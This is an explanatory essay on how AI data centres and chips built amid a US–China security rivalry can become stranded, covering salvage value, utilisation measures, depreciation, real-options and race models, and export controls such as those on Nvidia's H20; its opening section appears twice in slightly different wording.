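# How AI Computing Capacity Built for a Security Rivalry Can Become Stranded

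## What is stranded computing capacity?

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for the Chinese market, and in its next quarterly results it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025).

Computing capacity is the equipment that trains AI models and runs the finished models for users (inference), together with the buildings and power supply it needs. Companies and some governments are building it very fast, partly because they fear that a rival country will otherwise get ahead. Some of it may become what economists call stranded, meaning that no one will buy it, or no one will pay close to the expected price.

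### Idle, stranded and financially stranded

Idle capacity is equipment or buildings that are in place but doing no useful work, for any reason and any length of time. A chip waiting ten minutes for its next job is idle, and so is a finished data hall with no tenant.

Computing capacity is stranded when it has lost most of its expected value because of a change its builder did not plan for, and it has no other use worth nearly as much. A chip that wears out on schedule is not stranded, because its owner planned for the loss. A data hall whose tenant leaves is idle rather than stranded if another tenant will take it next month at a similar rent. The test is salvage value, which is what the asset is worth in its best remaining use, including resale, after the planned use has gone.

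The value of a chip such as Nvidia's H20 can depend heavily on where it is and who the customer is. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that H20s made up 17% of a shared cluster of 155,410 AI chips at the Chinese company Alibaba. Nvidia, meanwhile, wrote off chips of the same model in its accounts. Economists use the term asset specificity for how much less an asset is worth when it can't be put to the use, in the place or for the customer it was built for.

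The usual academic definition is looser. In *Introduction to Special Issue*, a survey of stranded assets in energy and the environment, Caldecott counts any asset that has suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". He and his colleagues proposed that wording because accountants, regulators and investors each had their own term for much the same loss. It would include a data centre that lost a fifth of its value in a bad year, though such a loss is hardly stranding.

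Capacity is financially stranded when it still runs but earns too little to repay what was spent on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, building, power and cooling, and about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies were quoting rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. Once the rack is built, the owner does best to keep it on for any rent above $190,000 a year, which is 97% below the lowest of those quotes. But to cover running costs and recover the $4.5 million over four years, even without interest, the owner needs about $1.3 million a year. If the rent falls between those two amounts, the owner will keep the rack running but won't recover the investment in that time.

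Whether today's sites fall in that range depends on the price one assumes. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, models a one-megawatt site that sells output at $0.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) against a full cost of $1.56. Running costs are only about $0.20 of that, so the modelled site would stay open but never repay its builders. Carpinelli and colleagues, however, find that a rack pays for itself in about a year. The two estimates imply revenues per rack that differ by a factor of ten or more. I would not rely heavily on either, because Kingsley assumed his token price, and the list rents Carpinelli and colleagues use are higher than what large customers pay under long contracts.

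## What is stranded computing capacity?

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, developed its H20 chip mainly for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the chip to China. In its next quarterly results, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025).

Computing capacity is the equipment that trains AI models and runs the finished models for users (called inference), along with the buildings and power supply it needs. Companies and some governments are building it very fast, partly because they fear that a rival country will get ahead. Some of it may end up with no buyer, or none at close to the expected price, which economists call stranding.

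### Idle, stranded and financially stranded

Idle capacity is equipment or buildings that are in place but doing no useful work, for any reason and any length of time. A chip that waits ten minutes for its next job is idle, and so is a finished data hall with no tenant.

Computing capacity is stranded when it has lost most of its expected value because of a change its builder did not plan for, and it has no other use worth nearly as much. A chip that wears out on schedule is not stranded, because its owner planned for the loss. A data hall whose tenant leaves is idle rather than stranded if another tenant will take it next month at a similar rent. The test is the asset's salvage value, which is what it is worth in its best remaining use, including resale, after the planned use has gone.

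The H20 shows how much a chip's value can depend on its location and customer. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a shared cluster of 155,410 AI chips at the Chinese company Alibaba, where H20s made up 17% of the fleet. These H20s were in use inside China, while others were a write-off in Nvidia's accounts. Economists use the term asset specificity for the degree to which an asset is worth less outside the use, place or customer its builder intended.

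The usual academic definition of stranding is looser. Caldecott, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, a survey of stranded assets and the environment, counts any asset that has suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". He and his colleagues proposed that wording because accountants, regulators and investors each had their own term for much the same loss. This definition would include a data centre that unexpectedly lost a fifth of its value, even though its owner could still use it.

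Computing capacity is financially stranded when it still runs but earns too little to repay its cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, building, power and cooling, and about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies were quoting rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. Once the rack is built, the owner does best to keep it running at any rent above $190,000 a year, so the lowest quoted rent could fall by 97% before it made sense to switch the rack off. But to recover the $4.5 million over four years, even without interest, the owner needs about $1.3 million a year, so a rack that earns between $190,000 and $1.3 million a year is financially stranded.

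Whether today's sites fall in that zone depends heavily on the assumed price. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) models a one-megawatt site that sells its output for $0.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) against a full cost of $1.56. Only about $0.20 of that is running costs, so the modelled site would stay open but never repay its builders. Carpinelli and colleagues, by contrast, find that a rack pays for itself in about a year. The two results imply revenues per rack that differ by a factor of ten or more. Both are weak evidence about today's sites, because Kingsley assumed his token price and Carpinelli and colleagues relied on list rents, which ignore the discounts in long contracts.

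The research firm Gartner (2026) warns that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be impaired, meaning written down to what the assets can still earn, by the end of 2030 if the present pace continues. Owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then, but *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. The $8.5 trillion includes a 12% return on capital, so part of the gap is forgone profit rather than lost money.

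Computing capacity can become stranded even though chips are scarce today, because a shortage describes the current market, while stranding concerns one asset over its whole life. In the opinion article *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) accepts that data centres are scarce now but still predicts a glut. Shortage and stranding can also occur at the same time, since a customer who needs 10,000 linked chips in one hall gains nothing from 10,000 scattered across a country.

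Engineers use "stranded" in a different sense, which can cause confusion. Li and colleagues apply it to free chips that sit on the wrong machines for the jobs in the queue, and Kingsley applies it to chips that operators hold back for bursts of demand. Those chips are idle, and better scheduling may bring them into use within the hour.

### The layers of an AI data centre

A data centre consists of several assets with different lifespans and resale prospects. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large sites by satellite, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost shares below come from Carpinelli and colleagues, who arrive at almost the same split. They class a further 5% of the total as miscellaneous.

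| Layer | What it does | Share of building cost | If the planned use disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in server racks | Do the arithmetic of training and inference | 67% | The owner can ship them, resell them or give them lighter work, where export rules allow |
| Network | Links the chips to each other and the site to the outside world | Not listed separately | Switches can move; buried fibre stays |
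| Land, building and cooling | House the racks and carry off their heat | 16% | Stay put; another data-centre tenant may move in |
| Electrical systems and grid connection | Bring power to the racks | 12%, on-site equipment only | Mostly stay put; useful to the next large power user at that spot |
| Dedicated power plants | Supply a site directly | Excluded | Can sell to the grid if a line reaches them |
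| Contracts | Bind tenants, lenders, landlords and utilities | None | Pass to others only on agreed terms, and may outlast the need |

Even an owner who resold every rack at its purchase price would recover only two thirds of the outlay, and racks fetch less each year. In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt American site, each dollar spent on servers and network equipment adds 24 cents to the annual cost, against 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building, because the equipment has a much shorter life. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. The computing equipment is the easiest part of the site to move, but it also loses value fastest while the owner waits for a buyer.

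Old chips can still be used for other work. At Alibaba, older and mid-range chips mostly run recommendation and image-recognition software, while the powerful H800 runs almost only generative AI. But more than 99% of jobs in that cluster specified an exact chip model, so they could not use spare chips of another type.

The network determines what the chips can do together, but it is easy to overlook because it costs less than they do. Li and colleagues measured 27% more bandwidth for a common communication step when the chips shared a switch than when they did not. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and a reseller who breaks up the cluster sells the parts without those connections.

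AI racks draw far more power per square metre than ordinary servers and need liquid cooling. A building designed for them can house ordinary servers, but its owner will have paid for cooling and wiring that those servers do not need.

Utilities often have to build power lines and substations before a data centre is finished. If the developer then cancels, or uses much less power than it announced, existing electricity customers can end up paying for them, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains. Developers make this more likely when they request connections for several competing sites at once, because the same expected demand then appears in the plans of several regions. Grid connections are scarce, so a connection can also be the most valuable part of a failed site. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) projects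 that 10–15% of the world's data centres will still be waiting on a delayed connection in 2030.

Contracts link the layers and determine who bears a loss first. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it, so the owner can collect the full rent on idle chips. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips that it often bought with borrowed money, depends on such contracts to satisfy its lenders. But *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than the term of its financing if chip generations change quickly or demand moves elsewhere.

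### Three measures of use

A report that a data centre is "60% used" can mean different things. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, proposed three separate rates at an industry conference in November 2026: the share of chips installed in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share steadily completing useful tasks, called effective utilisation.

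Take an invented site whose owner has bought 10,000 chips:

| Measure | Chips | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 9,000 | 90% |
| Allocated to customers | 6,000 | 60% |
| Effectively used | 2,500 | 25% |

The owner's advertised 90% and a critic's 25% can both be accurate. The gaps between the rows have different causes. A thousand chips are still in boxes, perhaps waiting for power. Three thousand are running without a customer, and these are the ones at risk of being stranded. The other 3,500 are rented by customers who get little done with them, which is wasteful but still earns the owner rent.

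Measures also use different denominators. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduling system for AI clusters, defines the allocation ratio as allocated chips divided by those available in the cluster. That formula would give the invented site a ratio of 67%, because it excludes the thousand chips in boxes.

Real clusters show such gaps. Alibaba's engineers raised the allocation ratio from 68% to 93% by running low-priority jobs on idle chips that could be reclaimed on demand. Yet in online inference, where models answer live users, the median chip used only 6% of its computing units. Less of the idle capacity is usable than this figure suggests, because generative models often fill a chip's memory while its arithmetic units sit idle, which makes the spare arithmetic hard to give to other jobs.

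*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) looks at the same cluster job by job. Of 40 million records of jobs placed on machines with enough chips, 52.7% were of jobs that never became ready to run. This is good evidence that counting allocated chips overstates how much work is being done, but it does not show that half the cluster was wasted, because the figure is a share of records, not of chip time. Most of the records are small batch jobs, with a median declared length of 25 minutes, and 92% of training jobs did become ready.

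Small losses also multiply. Kingsley's model starts from full theoretical output and applies six assumed factors:

0.85 × 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.596

These factors represent, in order, scheduling gaps, the reserve for bursts, awkwardly sized jobs, maintenance, answers that arrive too late and answers of too low quality. No single factor looks alarming, but together they reduce the site's output by 40%. A healthy data centre will therefore score well below 100% on effective utilisation, so a low score alone does not show that capacity is stranded.

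### How security rivalry enters the decision to build

In the most direct route, a ministry or agency buys machines or orders a site for its own military or intelligence work. This capacity depends on a budget and on the threat that justified the purchase. It is probably the smaller part of the total. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that an Epoch AI survey of 500 large AI systems found that most are privately owned.

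Governments can also subsidise or encourage others to build, through tax relief, cheap land, planning targets or new power lines. China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy steers data centres inland. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, state-owned telecom carriers hold a third of the country's capacity, so encouraging them to build is hard to distinguish from the state buying capacity itself. In the United States, most states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, though they may well be competing more with each other for investment than with China.

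Talk of a race also helps private building, because a company that presents its project as a national need may find it easier to win permits, investors and favourable rules. Inquirer's *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls* reports that after the H20 decision, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the question was "whether one of the world's largest markets will run on American platforms". He was defending his company's sales, but the argument may still be sincere. Commercial and national rivalry are hard to separate here. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute the building boom mainly to demand, with over a billion users in three years, but they also note that American firms that build too little could lose ground to Chinese ones. Spending totals don't show how much these companies would have built without a foreign rival.

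### The present scale

SemiAnalysis counts about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China. It counts about 15 gigawatts in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and 2 in Latin America. Roughly 20 further gigawatts in China have delivery dates, and another 30 have only been announced. Everlyn and colleagues built the Chinese figure from more than 1,000 individual facilities; earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. *Moving bits instead of watts* reports a similar distribution of data-centre electricity use, with about 45% of the world total in the United States and 25% in China.

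These counts cover all data centres, including those not used for AI, so they set an upper limit on AI capacity. They also measure power rather than computing. A gigawatt of older or weaker chips does much less work than a gigawatt of the newest, and export restrictions limit which chips Chinese operators can buy. Spending is a better guide to the AI portion alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

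### What can strand it

The threat that justified the capacity can fade or change, and the budgets and political support that depended on it can disappear with it. Export rules can keep chips from reaching the customers or countries they were meant for, as happened with the H20. Expectations about scaling, the belief that AI improves as developers use more computing, can also shift towards a different amount, type or location of equipment from what builders have already paid for.

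## When does AI capacity lose its value, and why do rivals build it early?

A data centre that loses its planned use does not lose its whole cost. Some of the money has usually come back as income by then, and the owner can still do something with what remains. The loss is:

Loss = U − max(E, N − C, R)

U is the sunk cost that income has not yet repaid. E is what the asset would still earn in its old use, after running costs. N is what it would earn in a new use, C is the cost of converting it, and R is its resale price. The owner can choose only one of keeping, converting or selling the asset, so only the largest of E, N − C and R counts. If that amount is larger than U, the owner still gets its money back, though perhaps with less profit than it hoped for.

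### A 100-megawatt site

At Epoch AI's per-gigawatt costs, a site with 100 megawatts of server power would cost $4.4 billion, with $3 billion for computing hardware and $1.4 billion for everything else. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes construction costs of $10 million per megawatt in the United States and about $6 million in China, and Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the 2026 figure at $11.3 million. At these rates, 100 megawatts would cost between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion, excluding servers. Epoch AI's $1.4 billion also covers land.

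The table below divides the $1.4 billion in the proportions that Carpinelli and colleagues found for a single rack. It uses the lifetimes assumed in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which are four years for computing hardware and 15 for the building, power and cooling. It also assumes that income repays each layer evenly over its life. The last two columns show what each layer would be worth in two invented cases in which something goes wrong after two years.

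| Layer ($ million) | Cost | Not yet repaid | Value if nobody wants a data centre there | Value if chip rents fall to $1 an hour everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Power and cooling | 840 | 730 | 200 | 290 |
| Building and other | 450 | 390 | 100 | 160 |
| Land | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 4,400 | 2,730 | 1,610 | 1,060 |
| Loss | | | 1,120 | 1,670 |

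If only the location fails, the owner ships the chips out and sells them, in this example for 40% of their original cost. A factory takes over the grid connection and some of the electrical equipment, and the building becomes a warehouse. The owner loses a fifth of the unrepaid cost of the chips and nearly three quarters of that of the power, cooling and building combined, so only the latter three layers are stranded.

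If rents fall everywhere, selling the chips does not help. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that buyers pay for the rents they expect to earn, so the resale price falls too. The owner's best choice is to keep renting out the chips. Three billion dollars buys about 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips. At $1 an hour each, rented 70% of the time, the chips bring in about $440 million a year, of which $190 million goes to running costs. Two more years would therefore yield $500 million, against $1.5 billion still to be repaid. The table assumes that the power and cooling systems and the building then sell for 40% of their unrepaid cost, and that the land keeps its full value.

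The date of the shock matters as much as its type. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100-megawatt site to take in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate it would repay its cost in about two years, after which the owner in the table would have no unrecovered investment to lose. Their figure assumes a rent of $10 per chip-hour, which they expect to fall each year as newer chips appear. An owner who opens two years later may pay much the same for the building but miss the high early rents. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to hurry even if they had no foreign rival.

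### When is a chip worth running?

Once the owner has bought a chip, the money is spent whether or not the chip runs, so the chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running cost.

That cost is small. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 chips draws a little over 100 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip with some allowance for cooling. American data centres pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. So the electricity for one chip costs:

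1.5 kW × $0.08 per kWh = $0.12 an hour

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a total running cost of about $0.30 an hour, which includes maintenance, networking and other items, as well as a larger allowance for electricity. Higher electricity prices would not change the result much, since they would have to rise about sevenfold to bring the running cost to $1 an hour.

To repay its cost in four years, a rack must earn $1.3 million a year, or about $2.10 an hour per chip. At rents between $0.30 and $2.10 an hour, the chip is financially stranded but keeps working. It can keep working even if its owner goes bankrupt. A new owner who buys the site for a quarter of its cost has far less to recover and can make a profit at rents that bankrupted the previous owner. The capacity then stays on the market and holds prices down for everyone else.

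The shutdown rule has one exception, when power is scarce. A site with no spare electricity can install a new chip only by removing an old one, so the old chip is worth keeping only if it earns as much, after costs, as the new one would. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of hardware, a chip costing $41,700 has a capital cost of about $1.14 an hour. If new chips rent for $10 an hour, each clears about $8.50 after running and capital costs, so the site should replace an old chip that clears $2. This is ordinary replacement, because the old chip still has value to someone with spare power. Swapping chips is less simple in practice because, as Rajgopal notes, new ones may need different power and cooling.

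Low prices alone, then, seldom leave chips idle. Chips usually sit idle for one of three reasons, none of which a lower rent would fix. The law may forbid selling or using them, however well they perform. They may lack power, a fast network, or software that customers know how to use. Or they may have no customers, because the cluster is too small for the jobs on offer, or too far from users, or because the people who need computing don't trust the owner with their data.

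A lack of power has so far been less costly than it sounds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so a delayed site may have little money tied up in them. They warn that this could change if operators sign longer contracts with chip designers, because delivery dates would be fixed in advance and chips could end up in warehouses until the site gets a grid connection.

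Owners can also choose to leave chips idle for a time. An owner who expects the market to recover may prefer this to leasing them out for five years at a low rent.

### How long does the equipment last?

If the chips in the table lasted four more years instead of two, they would bring in another $500 million at $1 an hour each. Any estimate of the loss therefore depends heavily on how long chips last, which investors have argued about since late 2025.

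The argument is about depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its expected life in the accounts. Rajgopal gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit although nothing real has changed. Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that the largest cloud and AI companies once assumed that servers last three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025, however, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta raised that of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half.

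The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

The physical evidence is against him. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists old Nvidia chips that Google and Microsoft withdrew from their clouds after seven to nine years, in no case because the chips had stopped working. It also disputes a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year. That figure comes from Meta's count of interruptions to a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, and a restart fixes most such interruptions. Operators at an American supercomputing centre replaced only six of about a thousand cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for one model and 0.82% for its successor.

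But a chip that still works perfectly can earn very little. Cloud companies withdrew those old chips after a period in which Nvidia released a new generation about every two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would move to a new generation every year. That may push rents down faster. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to the critics in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. He may be right, but better software also makes new hardware more productive, and customers can choose the new hardware instead.

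Cooper defends the companies on other grounds. Under the accounting rules, useful life means how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can assign different lives to similar servers and both be right. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also deduct the expected sale price before it spreads the cost, which narrows the gap in annual expense between short and long lives. And a company that overestimates useful life records a loss later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million for retiring some equipment early. These arguments answer the accusation of fraud well, but they are less reassuring to investors because Burry predicts just such later losses.

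The pattern of depreciation may matter more than its length. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, while companies depreciate it by the same amount every year. Suppose a chip's earnings fall by 30% a year and just repay its cost over five years. After two years, the accounts show 60% of the cost remaining, but only 39% of the chip's earnings are still to come. On $3 billion of hardware, the gap is about $640 million. An owner that loses its customers then has much less left than its accounts show, even if the five-year life is correct and nobody has hidden anything.

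American accounting rules can delay the correction further. As Rajgopal explains, a company must write equipment down only when the total cash it still expects from the equipment, with no discount for time, falls below the equipment's value in the accounts. Suppose a group of servers is on the books at $1.5 billion, but a buyer would value it at $1.2 billion. If the company expects the servers to bring in $1.6 billion, it writes off nothing. If it lowers that forecast to $1.4 billion, it must immediately write them down to $1.2 billion, a loss of $300 million. A small change in a forecast made by the company's own managers can therefore cause a large, sudden loss.

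In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the expected life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. CFO Dive reports that the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected only "a minimal benefit" to operating income. But the change cut the company's forecast of its 2026 capital spending from $190 billion to $175 billion, and Fortune (2026) notes that the amount Microsoft was investing stayed the same. The forecast fell because American companies generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can drop out of the spending total. The company still owes the rent, so headline capital spending is a poor guide to its commitments.

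A 25-year building will outlast about five sets of chips, so most of its value depends on equipment that nobody has designed yet. Some parts of the building will also wear out before the 25 years are up. International accounting rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately. Cooper notes that American rules do not, and he thinks early depreciation on AI infrastructure may be too low as a result. Chips are still the larger issue by value, since about two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

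### Assets that suit only one customer

The formula gives a large loss when an asset earns well in its old use and badly everywhere else. This is the asset specificity described in the previous section. The economist Oliver Williamson described several forms of it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Some assets, such as substations, are tied to a place. Some are designed for one task, like a chip built to run one company's software. Some depend on people with particular skills. Others, which Williamson called dedicated assets, are ordinary assets that the owner bought only because of one large customer.

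A data centre can have all four. Even its electrical equipment varies in specificity. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the research firm Bernstein attributes about 6% of a site's cost to generators and turbines and 5% to transformers. A generator can move to another site fairly easily. Makers build large transformers to order, which should lower their resale value, but North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a new one. A used transformer of the right voltage may therefore sell well while the shortage lasts.

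Chips are hard to value when their owner never offers them for sale or rent. Rajgopal gives the example of Meta, which runs its advertising systems on its own chips and does not rent them out. The chips may be worth far more to Meta than to any buyer.

Specificity also weakens the owner's bargaining position before anything has gone wrong, as Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A tenant might agree to pay $5 per chip-hour at a site where the next best tenant would pay $2. Once the site is finished, the tenant can threaten to leave unless the rent falls to $2.10. The owner should accept, since $2.10 is better than $2 and far above the running cost. Klein and his colleagues called the $3 difference between $5 and $2 an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning income that the owner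 needed to justify building but that the tenant can take away afterwards.

An owner who foresees this will refuse to build without a long contract, and a customer that can't offer one may have to build for itself. Both arrangements can get the site built, but they don't make it more useful to anyone else. If the need disappears, the loss is just as large, and the contract decides only who bears it. A government is an unusual customer because it can both end the need for the capacity and change the law that governs its other uses.

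### What is waiting worth?

A company has a reason to delay an investment it can't easily undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a project is irreversible, its return is uncertain, and time will reveal more about that return, then building today is justified only if the expected profit exceeds what the company would gain by waiting.

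Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will return either 180 or 40, with equal chance. Ignoring interest, building now is worth:

½ × 180 + ½ × 40 − 100 = 10

If the builder waits until the outcome is known, it builds only in the good case:

½ × (180 − 100) + ½ × 0 = 40

Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth four times as much because it avoids a loss of 60 in half of all cases.

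Demand for AI fits the theory well because it is hard to predict. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that after two years of growth at about 1,000% a year, it is nearly impossible to forecast the next year. This uncertainty makes information about demand valuable, though that information could as easily reveal a shortage of capacity as a glut.

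Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million, or about 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Most of that loss is interest, because their model discounts future income by 6% a year, and receiving $10 billion a year late at that rate costs about $570 million. They present the loss as very large, and it does exceed the cost of doubling the price of electricity, but a 5% change in revenue has a larger effect, changing the site's value by 8.5%, or about $850 million. A builder might therefore do well to wait a year if that were long enough to learn whether revenue would be much higher or lower than expected. This comparison is rough because the lifetime values are sensitive to assumptions about later generations of chips.

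The model excludes the customers that a late builder loses to a competitor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue separately that a developer with more computing power can train better AI models, attract more customers and build better tools for its next round of research. If they are right, delay costs more than $543 million, and how much more depends on what rivals do.

### What changes when a rival can build first?

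Return to the project that costs 100, and add a second builder with the same choice. Assume that whoever builds first takes the best customers, so that a late builder's good outcome falls from 180 to 100. The late builder then gains nothing even in the good case, and waiting is worth 0. Assume also that the market has room for both if they build together. The payoffs are:

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
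|---|---|---|
| **Builder builds now** | 10 each | Builder 10, rival 0 |
| **Builder waits** | Builder 0, rival 10 | 40 each |

If each rival expects the other to build, both build. The money is well spent half the time. Otherwise, each loses 60 at the same time, because the same bad news affects both.

The rivals don't have to build early. If each trusts the other to wait, both do better by waiting, with 40 each instead of 10. A builder should rush only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to build now, because at 75% the expected gain from waiting falls to 10. Since the choice depends on what each side believes about the other, a false report that a rival has broken ground can be enough to start the race.

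Trusting the rival to wait is no longer enough to prevent early building if the only early builder stands to gain a lot. If a sole early builder's good outcome is worth more than 240, building now is worth more than 40 even when the rival waits, so each side builds whatever it expects the other to do. Each then ends up with 10, when both could have had 40 by waiting. Which version describes AI depends on how much of the gain goes to the leader, and there is little evidence on that.

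Building capacity early can also keep a rival out. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence described an established firm that builds more than it needs and holds the surplus in reserve. A newcomer knows that the firm could raise output and push down prices, so it stays away. The owner planned for this surplus to sit idle, so it is not stranded by the definition used here.

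Dixit questioned whether the threat to flood the market was believable, because carrying it out after a competitor has entered may also hurt the established firm, and the competitor can work that out. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), he showed that capacity deters entry only to the extent that the owner would use it afterward. In his basic model, the firm builds no capacity that it would leave idle. AI chips meet his condition well. Their purchase cost is sunk and they cost about $0.30 an hour to run, so everyone knows that the owner will keep them running through a price war. The low running cost lets an owner operate at a loss for years and also makes early investment a convincing warning to others.

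States also build early for security. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody wants to attack. He argued that the problem is worst when striking first brings an advantage and when others can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Data centres make that distinction difficult. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, but the pictures don't show whether the chips inside are serving a shopping app or an intelligence agency. A cautious government may therefore treat a rival's commercial boom as a security threat and build more capacity of its own.

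Advice to governments can have the same effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank ten countries by how attractive they are for AI data centres. The United States ranks second. It would rise to first if its projects took nine months less and fall to fifth if they took a year longer. They write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout" but for democracies to gain relative to others. But a country improves its rank by building faster, and if all ten do so, their order stays roughly the same and total capacity grows sooner.

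The comparison with an arms race is limited because a data centre, unlike a missile, can earn revenue in peacetime. The two-builder model is also fragile, and it fails most plainly when the second builder loses little by being late. Waiting is worth half the difference between the late builder's good outcome and its cost, so at a cost of 100 it beats building now whenever that outcome is above 120. A rival must therefore take at least a third of the original 180 before it makes sense to rush. Falling prices also help the late builder. If the same computing power costs 80 by the time it builds, waiting is worth 10 even when the rival has taken the best customers, which is as much as building now is worth. A government that regards second place as a threat to its survival will not reason this way, and it may build even at an expected loss.

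The model also treats a data centre as a single purchase, when in practice the building comes first and the chips last. On Epoch AI's figures, the building and its systems account for about 32 of every 100 spent and the hardware for 68. A builder can put up the shell now, wait for news, and order the chips only in the good case:

½ × (180 − 100) − ½ × 32 = 24

That is better than committing the full 100 at once, and it largely preserves the builder's place in the race if chips are available when it wants them. In the bad case, the builder loses 32 instead of 60 and is left with an empty hall with a grid connection. Chip shortages weaken this strategy because a builder that must reserve chips years ahead has to commit most of the money before the news arrives.

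## How do export controls strand chips and data centres?

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale or transfer abroad, or requires a government licence for it. A new control can take away the customers who would have paid most for a chip, even though the chip is as fast as before. Nvidia lost most of the market for its H20 this way in April 2025. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia who built for Chinese tenants have faced a similar problem since the United States tightened its rules in November 2026.

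### The H20, a chip made for one market

US rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. In October 2023 the United States set limits based on a chip's TPP and its TPP per square millimetre. For a chip with the H20's TPP per square millimetre, the TPP limit was 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below it. Nvidia's H100, which the rules kept out of China, has a TPP of about 15,800.

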